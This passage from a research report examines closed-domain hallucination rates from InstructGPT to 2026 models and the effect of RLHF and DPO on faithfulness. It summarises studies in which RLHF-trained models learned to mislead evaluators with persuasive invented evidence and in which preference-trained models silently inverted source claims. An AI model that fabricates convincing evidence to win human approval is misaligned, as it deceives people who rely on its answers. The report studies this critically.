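Some outputs on closed-domain tasks are hard to label. One prompt in the paper gives a short piece of code and asks what a list called C is for. GPT-3 replied with four multiple-choice options and didn't choose one. A labeler might call the wrong options invented, or might decide that the model had failed to attempt the task. OpenAI had a separate yes/no question for failing to follow the task, but it did not publish how many outputs received both labels.

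Some of GPT-3's 41% may therefore come from outputs that were not attempts at the task. But excluding every failed attempt would not necessarily lower the rate, because a model can fail without inventing anything, for example by copying out an article it was asked to summarize.

OpenAI acknowledged that the test prompts probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage and made two further comparisons. First, it repeated the preference test with prompts customers had written for GPT-3, and the results did not change significantly. It did not report separate hallucination rates for those prompts.

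Second, it tested GPT-3 with a prefix, which is text added before the customer's prompt to show the model how to follow instructions. Two of the researchers spent an hour each competing to find the best prefix, as judged by the reward model's scores. Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the largest GPT-3 model 85% of the time when GPT-3 had no prefix and 71% of the time when it had one.

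The paper's hallucination chart includes a bar for GPT-3 with the prefix, but neither the paper's text nor the announcement gives the rate. That rate would have been the fairer baseline, because anyone could add a prefix to GPT-3 without retraining it. The published 41% doesn't show how much of InstructGPT's advantage a better prompt would have removed.

The customers were not typical users either, because for most of the project OpenAI chose its API users from a waitlist that began with its own employees. The InstructGPT models it offered customers in January 2022 were updated versions, trained on the same human feedback by a slightly different method. OpenAI did not publish a separate hallucination rate for them in the announcement.

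## Does training on human preferences increase or reduce invention?

InstructGPT hallucinated about half as often as GPT-3, but more than twice as often as the SFT model OpenAI built it from. RLHF was the only training step between the SFT model and InstructGPT, so it seems to have reversed part of the reduction in hallucination that came from training on example answers.

The reason isn't clear from OpenAI's figures. Later experiments suggest that the effect depends on what the preference labels reward. RLHF made summaries more accurate when OpenAI trained its labelers to care about accuracy. In recent open models, preference training has done little visible damage when the source matches the model's existing knowledge, but a great deal of damage when it doesn't.

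### Why the SFT model might have invented less

InstructGPT's rate of invention may be higher simply because its outputs were longer. If both models invented something equally often per sentence, and independently from one sentence to the next, InstructGPT's outputs would have to be 2.3 times as long as the SFT model's to turn a rate of 7.8% into 17.2%, or 2.9 times as long to reach 21%. That is possible, because the contractors' demonstrations that the SFT model imitated were fairly short, averaging 38 tokens for contractors' prompts and 88 tokens, or about 65 words, for customers' prompts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* also lists "long hedging answers to simple questions" among InstructGPT's remaining mistakes.

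A summary can also avoid invention by including almost no information. "The council voted on Tuesday" is a faithful but useless summary of the Westmere item. In a test of toxic language, the SFT model was the least toxic but labelers liked its outputs least, and OpenAI suspected that it might be giving "very short or degenerate responses". That test used different prompts, though. On customers' prompts, labelers preferred the SFT model to GPT-3 even when GPT-3 had a prefix to help it, so the SFT model's outputs were not worthless in general.

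The instruction to put helpfulness first in training may also have contributed. A labeler who noticed an invented detail could still have ranked the output highly because the rest of it was more useful.

Labelers who missed the invented detail would have had even less reason to mark the answer down, since they would have seen only a fuller answer. This could have taught the model to invent details regardless of what the instructions said about truthfulness. In the final evaluation, missed errors lower the measured rate of invention. If labelers missed more inventions in InstructGPT's polished outputs than in the SFT model's, the real gap between the two models is wider than the published one.

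During RLHF, OpenAI also trained InstructGPT on some of GPT-3's original task, predicting web text, because the model was otherwise getting worse at standard tests. This may also have made InstructGPT behave slightly more like GPT-3. OpenAI trained a version without this task, but the paper's text doesn't include a separate hallucination rate for it.

The published rates can't separate these explanations. Sentence-level rates would show how much of the gap is due to length, and a rate for only the outputs that did the task properly would show whether thin answers contribute to it. Separating the effect of the helpfulness instruction from that of missed errors is harder, because OpenAI would have had to train one model on rankings that put truthfulness first and another on rankings by people who had checked every statement.

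Human preferences had some influence even on the SFT model, because OpenAI trained several candidates and chose the one whose outputs the reward model scored highest.

### When labelers cared about accuracy

OpenAI had already used RLHF for summarization, and there it improved accuracy. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, started with models that they had fine-tuned on Reddit users' summaries of their own posts. They then applied RLHF, which rewarded each summary as follows:

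reward = reward model's score − β × log(*p*_new / *p*_SFT)

Here *p*_new and *p*_SFT are the probabilities that the new model and the SFT model give to the summary. The second term penalizes the new model for diverging from the SFT model, and β sets the size of the penalty. InstructGPT's training used a similar penalty.

The penalty matters because a reward model only approximates what people like. Stiennon and colleagues trained several summarizers with different penalty strengths (β). As the penalty weakened, labelers at first liked the summaries more, then less, and eventually the reward model tended to give higher scores to summaries that labelers liked less.

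For the main comparison, labelers scored summaries from 1 to 7 on accuracy (how far the summary's claims were stated in the post), coverage of the important points, coherence and overall quality. The RLHF models beat the SFT models on all four, with the largest gain in coverage. The larger RLHF model, with 6.7 billion parameters, got a perfect overall score for 45% of its summaries, compared with 20% for the SFT model of the same size.

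One of the paper's examples shows how a summary can gain detail without inventing much. A Reddit user wants tips for a first date at the beach. The SFT model's summary mentions the date, the beach and the question of what to bring. The RLHF model's summary adds that this is his first ever date, that he is cycling there, and that he is "a bit nervous and excited". All of this is in the post, except that he described himself as "really nervous". (The user's own summary says "terrified", where his post says "a bit scared".)

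Two differences may explain why RLHF improved accuracy in Stiennon and colleagues' summarization study but apparently increased invention in InstructGPT. First, the summaries had to be under 48 tokens, so length had less room to matter. The RLHF summaries were still longer, and length explained about a third of the larger model's advantage over the SFT model in labelers' preferences. Second, accuracy was central to the labelers' judgments. Stiennon and colleagues judged a summary by how faithfully it conveyed the post to someone who couldn't read it, and they trained labelers until they agreed with the researchers 77% of the time. InstructGPT's labelers ranked everything from stories to emails, mainly for helpfulness.

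So the study's results fit both the length explanation and the helpfulness explanation, and don't show which is right. The study also doesn't give a hallucination rate. An average accuracy score can rise while the share of summaries with an invented detail stays the same, for instance if the errors become less serious.

When Stiennon and colleagues swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the larger reward model scored the original higher 97.2% of the time, so it could detect an obvious contradiction. But it was biased toward longer summaries. When labelers improved a summary by shortening it, as they would by deleting an unsupported sentence, the reward model scored the improved version higher only 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time.

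### A confident tone hides errors

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether tone affects which errors annotators notice. They gave five models news articles to summarize, product specifications to turn into descriptions, and how-to questions with no source text. Hidden instructions told the models to answer assertively, cautiously, in simple language, or in complex language. Crowd workers marked each response for several kinds of error, and the researchers carefully labeled a smaller sample themselves.

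One of the errors, "inconsistency", meant misrepresenting or changing information from the request. This is close to faithfulness, though it describes contradictions better than additions. The table excludes responses in which the model refused to answer.

| Hidden instruction | Inconsistent, according to crowd workers | Inconsistent, according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0% | 15.2% |
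| Be assertive | 2.6% | 19.3% |
| Be cautious | 8.5% | 14.6% |

Crowd workers marked errors at about a third of the researchers' rate in ordinary responses, and about a seventh in assertive ones. The researchers' labels suggest that telling a model to be assertive does not reduce its errors, but a developer who relied on the crowd workers' labels would conclude that it halves them.

Judging by their percentages, the researchers labeled only about 50 to 60 responses per row, so the rise from 15.2% to 19.3% amounts to two responses and could easily be chance. They also acknowledge that their labels were not strictly unbiased. But neither problem seems large enough to explain the difference between 2.6% and 19.3%.

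Hosking and colleagues also checked how much each type of error affects people's overall opinion of a response. In an earlier experiment with 900 responses, one group of crowd workers marked errors and a different group gave each response an overall score from 1 to 5. Refusing to answer lowered the score most, while factual errors and inconsistency with the request lowered it much less. Scores rose with length until the responses became repetitive.

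Assertiveness, by contrast, correlated with higher scores (0.68). A reward model fitted to these scores would learn to penalize refusals and reward assertiveness, but would learn little about whether a response keeps to the source.

It is less clear whether RLHF makes models more assertive. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2 13B, which was trained with RLHF, was more assertive than Cohere's Command models at the same level of quality, but they call this evidence preliminary. The models came from different companies and differed in many ways besides RLHF. OpenAI's labelers also had more training than these crowd workers, so they probably missed fewer errors.

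### More convincing wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested the missed-error explanation more directly in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They had people judge the same model's answers from before and after RLHF. The questions were about passages averaging 5,000 tokens, and each had two possible answers. The model chose one and wrote an argument for it.

Wen and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on answers and arguments from an earlier study, then trained it with RLHF in two ways. One version used a reward model fitted to judgments of such arguments that people had made without a time limit. The other used a general reward model fitted to votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two chatbots.

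Thirty-five people from Upwork judged answers to 250 questions. They could see the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The second measure below covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF.

| Reward model | Measure | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-specific | Judgments that were wrong | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Task-specific | Wrong answers that people accepted | 41.0% | 65.1% |
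| General | Judgments that were wrong | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| General | Wrong answers that people accepted | 46.7% | 70.2% |

With two answers to choose from, a 58.5% error rate is worse than chance. The model's answers had barely improved, but human approval of them rose by 6.0 percentage points with the task-specific reward model and 9.4 with the general one.

The model made up evidence both before and after RLHF, but the evidence was more persuasive afterward. Before RLHF, it was sometimes nonsensical or unrelated to the answer. When asked about open-access journals, the RLHF model supported its answer with an invented quotation about economic benefits, including $1.7 billion a year for the UK. An evaluator agreed and gave the statistics as a reason.

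Wen and colleagues found that people became worse at catching a model's fabrications after RLHF, so measured hallucination rates could fall even if the true rate stayed the same. Their study doesn't show that RLHF made fabrications more common, because it did not count them.

The effect was probably smaller for InstructGPT, because OpenAI's labelers could usually read the whole source. Wen and colleagues' evaluators had three minutes for 5,000-token passages, which is too little time to read them carefully. But people now use language models on reports and contracts much longer than those passages, and they are unlikely to read them in full.

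Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for being correct instead of a reward that imitated human approval. These models gave more correct answers, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. The problem was therefore the reward rather than reinforcement learning itself.

### The same model after each stage of training

Since InstructGPT, many developers have adopted direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. Some then add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where the reward depends on something a program can check, such as the solution to a math problem. The developers of Tulu-3 and OLMo-3, two families of open models, have released copies from different stages of training, so anyone can test the same model before and after preference training.

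*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) used 940 pairs of short documents. Each pair differed only in the central claim, which the model agreed with in one document and disagreed with in the other. For example, one document might report that a large study found that smoking causes lung cancer, while the other reports that the study found the opposite. A faithful summary of the second document has to report the false finding, though the model may add a clearly separate disclaimer.

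Another language model judged the summaries. When asked simply for a summary, every model tested was close to 100% faithful on documents that it agreed with. Zahraei and colleagues subtracted the share of faithful summaries on documents that the model disagreed with, which gave the following gaps in percentage points:

| Model | Gap after SFT | Gap after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3 8B | 6.3 | 26.1 |
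| Tulu-3 70B | 4.2 | 31.2 |
| OLMo-3 7B | 5.0 | 11.3 |

RLVR made little difference. The final versions of the two Tulu-3 models had gaps of 23.2 and 31.4 points.

The near-perfect scores on agreeable documents suggest that preference training did not make these models generally prone to inventing things. But the documents averaged only 264 words, and a test on which every model does well can't reveal small differences. A long meeting transcript might have revealed some.

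Zahraei and colleagues distinguish the failures they measured from hallucination, which they define as fabricating content absent from the source. Some of these failures would still count as closed-domain hallucinations in this report. The worst is silent inversion, in which the summary states the opposite of the source without warning. Any annotator who compared the two would call that a contradiction. On sensitive subjects such as health misinformation and social bias, Tulu-3 70B silently inverted the source in 6.2% of summaries after SFT and 46.9% after DPO. Refusals to summarize also lower the faithfulness score, although they contain no fabricated content.

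Failures were milder on real documents. Zahraei and colleagues gave seven models 328 real posts containing health misinformation. With a plain request, between 37% and 46% of the models' summaries were unfaithful, but silent inversion almost disappeared, with two cases in 4,592 responses. Most of the failures were hedges that many annotators would accept, such as writing that a post "claims" something it presents as confirmed.

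Preference training caused only part of the gap. Zahraei and colleagues trained their own models from Llama-3.1-8B using Tulu-3's data. The gap was 9.7 points after SFT and 21.8 after DPO, so over 40% of the final gap was already there after SFT. Training on safety examples was also only part of the cause. Without those examples, the final gap was still 20.2 points, although summaries on sensitive subjects became 7.5 points more faithful.

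They also scored the summaries with Tulu-3's reward model. The faithful summary scored higher in 97.4% of pairs on subjective topics, such as political opinions, but in only 78.6% of pairs on sensitive topics. This suggests the reward favors faithfulness less strongly on the topics where models are most often unfaithful, although a second way of pairing the summaries gave conflicting results. Tulu-3's preference labels came largely from a language model rating the answers, so these results are better evidence about preference training in general than about what people prefer.

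### Models that reason first

Developers now also train models to write out their reasoning before they answer. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization*, compared such models with ones that answer immediately. They had 28 models summarize 1,800 conversations, from casual chats to long meetings. A language model then split each summary into single facts and checked each one against the conversation.

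The version of Qwen3-235B that answers immediately had 95.3% of its facts supported, compared with 93.9% for the reasoning version. The unsupported share was nearly a third higher in the reasoning version, at 6.1% compared with 4.7%. DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, scored 95.7%, and its V3 model scored 96.2%. The two versions of GLM-4.6 tied at 95.5%.

These are rates per fact, so longer summaries would not automatically raise them. The reasoning models also included more of the key facts from the conversations. R1's summaries covered 71.7% of them, compared with 60.1% for V3's. Many users would accept an error rate half a percentage point higher in exchange for that extra coverage.

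The comparison can't establish that training a model to reason makes it invent more, because the paired versions may differ in other parts of their training. In *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 58 sources and found no comparison under matched conditions showing that a particular change improved reasoning while making a model less factually reliable.

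The choice of training stages may also matter. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* that reinforcement learning without an initial round of fine-tuning introduces "more nuanced hallucinations", a phrase that describes the kind of hallucination rather than the number. They tested open-domain questions, so the result may not hold for summaries.

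Asking an existing model to reason, rather than training it to, has also given discouraging results. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, the gap for Llama-3.1-70B grew from 26.1 to 40.7 points when Zahraei and colleagues asked it to reason before summarizing. *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization* (2025) compares a plain prompt for GPT-4.1 with four alternatives, including step-by-step reasoning. The plain prompt scored best on both of the paper's automatic measures of faithfulness, averaged across eight sets of documents.

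### When the labels reward faithfulness

Preference training can also reduce invention if the preferred answers are the faithful ones. *TrueBrief* (2026) applies DPO to pairs of summaries in which only the preferred one is free of hallucinations. For reasoning models, *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) and *FaithRL* (2026) describe rewards that account for whether each reasoning step is faithful, and both report better results than ordinary reinforcement learning.

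Example answers can teach a model to invent, just as preferences can. *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning* (2024) argues that SFT can increase hallucination, mostly on open-domain questions. The BBC journalists' summaries, which contain many additions, may have had the same effect in a closed domain. InstructGPT's SFT model may have had a low hallucination rate partly because OpenAI's contractors wrote short answers that kept to the source. Longer or more imaginative demonstrations might have produced a quite different model.

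A final experiment by Zahraei and colleagues provides the best evidence that the preference data matters. They rebuilt the preference pairs so that faithful summaries of disagreeable documents became the preferred answers, and reran only the DPO stage. The gap fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points, close to the 9.7 points that their own models had shown after SFT. If the two runs are comparable, changing which summaries were preferred removed nearly all of the unfaithfulness that DPO had added.

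## How often do people find invented facts in later models' output?

Nobody seems to have repeated OpenAI's 2022 measurement on a newer model. In later studies, people checked other kinds of output, such as news summaries and medical notes, and often counted sentences or graded whole answers instead. They found rates from 1.47% of sentences to 95% of responses, and differences in task and unit explain much of that range.

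### GPT-4's 29-point improvement

OpenAI published its next comparison in the *GPT-4 System Card*. On internal evaluations, GPT-4 scored 29 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 model at avoiding closed-domain hallucinations and 19 points higher at avoiding open-domain ones. GPT-3.5 was the family of models behind the first version of ChatGPT.

The card doesn't give a hallucination rate for either model. If the score is the share of responses without a hallucination, GPT-3.5 must have hallucinated in at least 29% of its responses for GPT-4 to score 29 points higher, and GPT-4's rate could have been anything from 0% to 71%. The improvement could have been a fall from 30% to 1%, for example, or from 80% to 51%.

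This evidence comes from both human evaluations and classifications by GPT-4. The card doesn't separate the two, so some of the 29 points may reflect GPT-4's classifications of its own outputs. OpenAI had also trained GPT-4 to hallucinate less, using data from earlier models such as ChatGPT. If the test prompts resembled that data, the improvement on other prompts may have been smaller.

### Six models on the same inputs

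RAGTruth reports hallucination rates for six chat models, which readers can compare directly because Niu and colleagues gave every model the same inputs. The models summarized news articles, answered everyday questions using three retrieved passages per question, and wrote descriptions of restaurants and bars from Yelp records that included up to three customer reviews.

Two annotators with degrees in English, communications or a related field independently marked the hallucinated spans in each response for $25 an hour. A third review followed if their marks differed considerably. The two annotators agreed on whether a response contained a hallucination 91.8% of the time. That corresponds to a kappa of about 0.83 if each flagged about 43% of responses, the overall rate.

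The response-level rates below come from the paper's counts.

| Model | Answers | Descriptions | News summaries | All responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4.2% | 28.1% | 7.8% | 13.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 7.6% | 26.3% | 5.7% | 13.5% |
| Llama-2-70B | 32.4% | 83.5% | 22.5% | 47.0% |
| Llama-2-13B | 40.3% | 95.2% | 31.3% | 56.6% |
| Llama-2-7B | 51.6% | 86.0% | 46.0% | 61.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 38.2% | 92.7% | 65.4% | 65.9% |

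(The paper lists 48 hallucinated answers for GPT-4, but its totals add up only if the number is 42, which gives the 4.2% in the table. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports 4.4% for a slightly smaller set of the same answers.)

Within the Llama 2 family, larger models hallucinated less in answers and summaries. This pattern did not hold for descriptions, perhaps partly because Niu and colleagues used a compressed copy of the largest model. All three Llama models had been through RLHF and came out a year after InstructGPT, but their hallucination rates were still 47% to 62%, so neither a later release date nor human feedback guarantees a low rate.

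Every model did worst on descriptions, partly because the models often mishandled the records' opening hours and attributes. Another reason is the labeling rule for blank fields. If a record leaves the Wi-Fi field blank and the model writes that the bar has no Wi-Fi, the annotators mark a hallucination, because the records use "No" or "False" when something is absent. Niu and colleagues also count true statements that aren't in the record as hallucinations, such as that a restaurant takes credit cards when the record doesn't mention payment. They tag both kinds of case separately, so a researcher who disagrees with either rule can remove those cases.

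The gap between descriptions and answers also depends on whether responses or words are counted. When Huang and Lane counted marked words in the test portion, the share was 4.0% for descriptions and 4.1% for answers.

GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 are practically tied in RAGTruth, which is hard to reconcile with the 29-point advantage the system card reports for GPT-4. If the score works as described above, GPT-3.5 must have hallucinated in at least 29% of OpenAI's test cases, but its rate in RAGTruth is less than half that. OpenAI may have chosen harder prompts. It may also have improved GPT-3.5, since Niu and colleagues used versions of both models from June 2023, three months after GPT-4's release.

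Even within one collection, a model's rate can depend on which inputs are counted. Niu and colleagues randomly set aside 450 inputs for testing hallucination detectors, and all four models with a published rate for that portion had a lower rate there than overall. GPT-4's rate was 9.3% instead of 13.7%, and Llama-2-7B's was 51.8% instead of 61.8%. A ten-point gap is far too large to be chance in a random sample of 450, and the paper's main text doesn't explain it. The annotators may have labeled or reviewed that portion differently. A newer model's rate on the 450 inputs is therefore best compared with the older models' rates on those inputs, not with their overall rates.

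### Doctors checking medical notes

The lowest rate, 1.47% of sentences, comes from clinical notes. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 write notes from transcripts of consultations, nearly all of them mock consultations in primary care. They ran 18 experiments with 25 transcripts each, mostly to compare prompts and ways of organizing the work. The experiments produced 450 notes containing 12,999 sentences.

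Fifty doctors checked the notes and were paid £5 per note. For each note, two of them compared every sentence with the transcript and labeled it a hallucination if the transcript didn't support it. They graded a hallucination as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. A senior clinician settled disagreements.

The 191 sentences with hallucinations were of four types:

| Type | Sentences | What the model did |
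|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | 82 | Added something that was not in the transcript |
| Negation | 56 | Denied a clinically relevant fact |
| Contextual | 33 | Mixed up unrelated topics |
| Causality | 20 | Gave a cause for a condition without explicit support |

The notes averaged 29 sentences, so about 35% of notes would contain a hallucination if the errors fell at random. The true share is probably lower because the errors were clustered. One experiment, in which the model first broke the transcript into separate facts, produced 54 hallucinations in 25 notes, while another produced 3.

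The 1.47% is therefore an average over good and bad setups. It isn't purely a rate for GPT-4, because clinicians wrote the notes in one experiment, and in another the model had to revise a note that already contained hallucinations and omissions.

Two other details could have lowered the count. The checking software highlighted the transcript sentences that most resembled the text under review. This saves time, but a doctor who sees a similar sentence may miss a small difference and accept the note. In addition, all the researchers worked for Tortus AI, whose product used the first prompts they tested, and the senior clinicians who settled disagreements were part of the company's team.

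Asgari and colleagues also counted omissions, which hallucination rates leave out. The notes omitted 1,712 relevant sentences, or 3.45% of the 49,590 in the transcripts. Only 16.7% of the omissions were major, compared with 44% of the hallucinations, but omissions were so much more common that major omissions outnumbered major hallucinations by 286 to 84.

Comparisons with human writers have had mixed results. In Asgari and colleagues' study, the clinicians' notes had slightly more hallucinations than the model's, but fewer omissions. In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, physicians' notes got full marks for correctness in 91% of 150 ratings, compared with 65% for the model's notes. Correctness is a broader standard than faithfulness, and neither result is strong evidence of which kind of note would be safer for a patient.

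### Other medical rates

Other medical studies count different things, so their figures are not directly comparable with 1.47%. Several are about AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the note.

In *Eliminating Nonvalue-Added Tasks in Health Care*, physicians rated 68 notes that an AI scribe wrote in an orthopedic office and gave six of them (8.8%) 3 or less out of 5 because of critical inaccuracies. The paper describes only one of the six as a clear hallucination, in which the model repeatedly inserted a three-word phrase that nobody had said. In the other five, the model mistook background talk or fragments of conversation for details of the visit. A strict annotator would probably call all six hallucinated, so the rate is 1.5% or 8.8% depending on the definition. Notes with smaller errors may have scored 4, in which case neither rate includes them.

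*Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* uses a much smaller unit. It divides simulated medication histories into 2,160 data points, such as the name and strength of a medicine, and compares each with a human scribe's record. The AI scribe got 36 data points wrong (1.7%) and left out 10. Nine of the 36 errors were wrong dates of birth. Errors are easy to spot because every data point has a known correct value.

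In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, 47% of staff who answered a survey reported seeing hallucinations in an AI scribe's output. Because this is a share of users rather than notes, a tool that invents something in one note out of a hundred could easily reach 47% if staff used it often enough.

At the other extreme, MDedge reports that Mendel, a clinical AI company, found at least one hallucination in almost every summary of patient records by GPT-4o and Llama-3. Mendel counted whole summaries and defined hallucination broadly. According to Clinical Trials Arena, the definition included content that was "too general" as well as incorrect content. The library summary could fail that standard just for stating that the closure "will save money".

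Reviews of this literature therefore give very wide ranges. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting such studies, cites hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. The lower figure matches Asgari and colleagues' rate, which is per sentence rather than per summary. *Beyond human ears* cites rates of around 1% to 3% for AI scribes and adds that some studies count only factual inaccuracies, while others also count omissions and clinical inconsistencies.

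### Journalists checking answers about the news

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC organized a much larger check of AI assistants, reported in the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 questions about the news. Most of the broadcasters translated the questions first. The journalists rated 2,709 answers, grading each as having no issues, some issues or significant issues on accuracy, sourcing and several other criteria.

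They found significant issues in 45% of answers, and issues of any severity in 81%. The most common significant issues were with sourcing, in 31% of answers, and accuracy, in 20%.

Neither of these is a closed-domain hallucination rate, because the user doesn't supply a source. The assistant searches for one, so it can give a wrong answer because it found a bad article or because it misreported a good one. Each question began by asking the assistant to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, but the assistant could also use other sources.

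The sourcing criterion comes closest to faithfulness, since it covers whether the source that the assistant provided supported its claims. But an answer could also fail for providing no source, even if everything in it was true and came from a real article. The accuracy criterion mostly concerns whether claims match the facts, and the EBU (2025) announcement lists outdated information as an accuracy problem. An assistant that faithfully repeated an earthquake's death toll from a week-old article could fail on accuracy without inventing anything.

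A single answer can combine different failures. Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute. Gemini based part of its reply on a satirical radio segment, which it presented as a serious source. It also added words to a quotation from the segment and linked to a British newspaper's video that contained none of the information. Only the altered quotation is clearly a closed-domain hallucination. Using satire as evidence is bad judgment, but it doesn't require misquoting the satire.

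The sourcing criterion also strongly affected the ranking. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. These differences are too large to be due to chance, but they may reflect how Gemini displayed its links more than how often it invented facts.

The choice of questions also affected the results. Excluding sourcing problems, 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had a significant issue, compared with 48% of answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war. With only 30 questions, replacing a few could have changed the overall rate by several percentage points, no matter how many journalists rated the answers.

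The BBC ran a smaller study earlier in 2025. DW, the German broadcaster, reports that almost a fifth of the answers citing BBC content in that study introduced factual errors. This is closer to a closed-domain measure, because the journalists could compare each answer with a BBC article it cited.

### Human ratings of 2026 models

Published human ratings of 2026 models on closed-domain tasks are scarce. *Faithful by Design* (2026) includes one such model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, along with the older GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models summarized clinical trials for three kinds of reader. A single annotator scored 51 pairs of texts from 1 to 3 on six aspects of faithfulness, where 3 is fully faithful. The three models had broadly similar scores, with the largest differences on unsupported claims and selective reporting.

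These scores don't translate into a hallucination rate. For example, the average for selective reporting was 2.71. If every score was a whole number, between 8 and 15 of the 51 pairs (16% to 29%) could have scored below the maximum. Selective reporting also differs from invention, since a summary can mislead by including only the favorable results. With one annotator and roughly 17 pairs per model, the study is too small to rank the models.

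In other recent figures, familiar terms refer to different measurements. *HalluScore* (2026), a set of questions with human labels, uses the category "faithfulness hallucination" for answers that misinterpret the question. It also labels a correct answer "no hallucination" even if the answer includes some inaccurate details, which it records separately. Under RAGTruth's rules, one unsupported detail makes an answer hallucinated.

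Techzine's *New OpenAI models hallucinate more often than their predecessors* reports hallucination rates of 16% for o1, 33% for o3 and 48% for o4-mini in OpenAI's own tests on PersonQA. These are open-domain rates, because PersonQA asks about people without supplying a source.

### Which rates are comparable?

The table lists the main figures. FaithBench is included because it covers later models such as GPT-4o, but it deliberately uses difficult summaries.

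| Study | Output | Unit | Sample | Who checked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's InstructGPT paper | Closed-domain tasks from customers | Response | Not reported | Contractors | InstructGPT 21%, GPT-3 41% |
| Niu and colleagues | GPT-4 answers from passages | Response | 989 | Two annotators | 4.2% |
| Niu and colleagues | GPT-4 news summaries | Response | 943 | Two annotators | 7.8% |
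| Niu and colleagues | GPT-4 business descriptions | Response | 1,033 | Two annotators | 28.1% |
| FaithBench | GPT-4o summaries of difficult passages | Response | About 61 | Usually three annotators | 39% with unwanted hallucinations |
| Asgari and colleagues | Medical notes, nearly all by GPT-4 | Sentence | 12,999 | Two doctors | 1.47% |
| *Eliminating Nonvalue-Added Tasks in Health Care* | Orthopedic notes | Note | 68 | Physicians | 8.8% with critical inaccuracies |
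| *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* | Medication histories | Data point | 2,160 | Comparison with a human scribe | 1.7% wrong |
| EBU | Four assistants' answers about news | Response | 2,709 | Journalists | 31% with significant sourcing issues |
| *Faithful by Design* | Clinical trial summaries by three models | Score from 1 to 3 | 51 pairs | One annotator | 2.71 for selective reporting |

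Comparisons within a study are usually sound, because the same rules applied to every model. For example, GPT-4 did hallucinate less than Llama 2 on RAGTruth's inputs. But rates from different rows mostly can't be compared safely, even if both count responses.

InstructGPT's 21% is not directly comparable with GPT-4's rates in RAGTruth, because the tasks and labels differ. The rate appears to have fallen by nearly two-thirds if the comparison uses GPT-4's 7.8% on news summaries, but to have risen by a third if it uses GPT-4's business descriptions. OpenAI's closed-domain prompts were a mixture of customers' tasks that matches none of RAGTruth's three tasks. Niu and colleagues also counted every unsupported detail, including true ones, while OpenAI's labelers answered a single yes/no question and may have let some true additions pass.

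### Has the rate fallen since 2022?

Later models probably invent facts less often, but nobody seems to have shown this with human labels on the same inputs. The most direct evidence of improvement is OpenAI's 29-point difference between two of its models, though some of the labels were automatic and RAGTruth found no such gap.

The BBC's two rounds of research allow another partial comparison. The share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37% within a few months. If the second figure comes from the BBC's share of the answers to the 30 questions, about 120, its margin of error is about 9 points, so the fall is probably not just chance. But the researchers changed parts of the method between rounds, including using free versions of the assistants in the second. The figure also combines every kind of issue, so it could have fallen because the assistants showed better links.

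Medical notes allow a less direct comparison. Asgari and colleagues report that an earlier study by Moramarco and colleagues, using mock consultations from the same collection, found 3.9 errors per note written by BART, an older model, and 1 per note written by a human. Their own study found slightly fewer hallucinations in GPT-4's notes than in clinicians'. The raw counts aren't comparable, because different people did the checking and "errors" may cover more than invention, but each model can be compared with the human writers in its own study. BART made about four times as many errors as the human writers, while GPT-4 did about as well or slightly better. Despite the small sample, this is decent evidence that GPT-4 invents less than BART did, though it doesn't show how either compares with InstructGPT.

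Researchers could compare newer models with older ones more directly by testing them on RAGTruth's inputs. *LEMON* (2026) describes such a test of three small models, Mistral-Nemo-12B and two versions of Qwen2.5, but another language model labeled the responses. An audit of 90 responses found that the labeling model mainly erred by flagging too much, especially in answers and descriptions. Comparing its labels with the original human ones could therefore make the newer models look worse than they are.

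Human labels for such a test would not be expensive. Suppose two annotators each checked one old and one new model's responses to the 450 test inputs, without knowing which model wrote each response. If each check took 264 seconds, as Rashkin and colleagues' annotators needed for a news summary, the work would take 132 hours and cost about $3,300 at RAGTruth's hourly rate. The old responses would need new labels because the original annotators may have been stricter or more lenient than the new ones. To measure the change since 2022, researchers would also need InstructGPT's responses to the same inputs, which RAGTruth doesn't include.

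## Can automatic judges stand in for human annotators?

An automatic judge is a model that labels outputs as supported or unsupported in place of a person. Some judges are small classifiers trained for this task, and others are general-purpose language models that follow written instructions. Both can label thousands of outputs that people would need weeks to read. But in recent tests against human labels, even good judges mislabeled roughly a quarter of responses, so a hallucination rate based only on a judge's labels can be quite inaccurate.

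### Entailment classifiers

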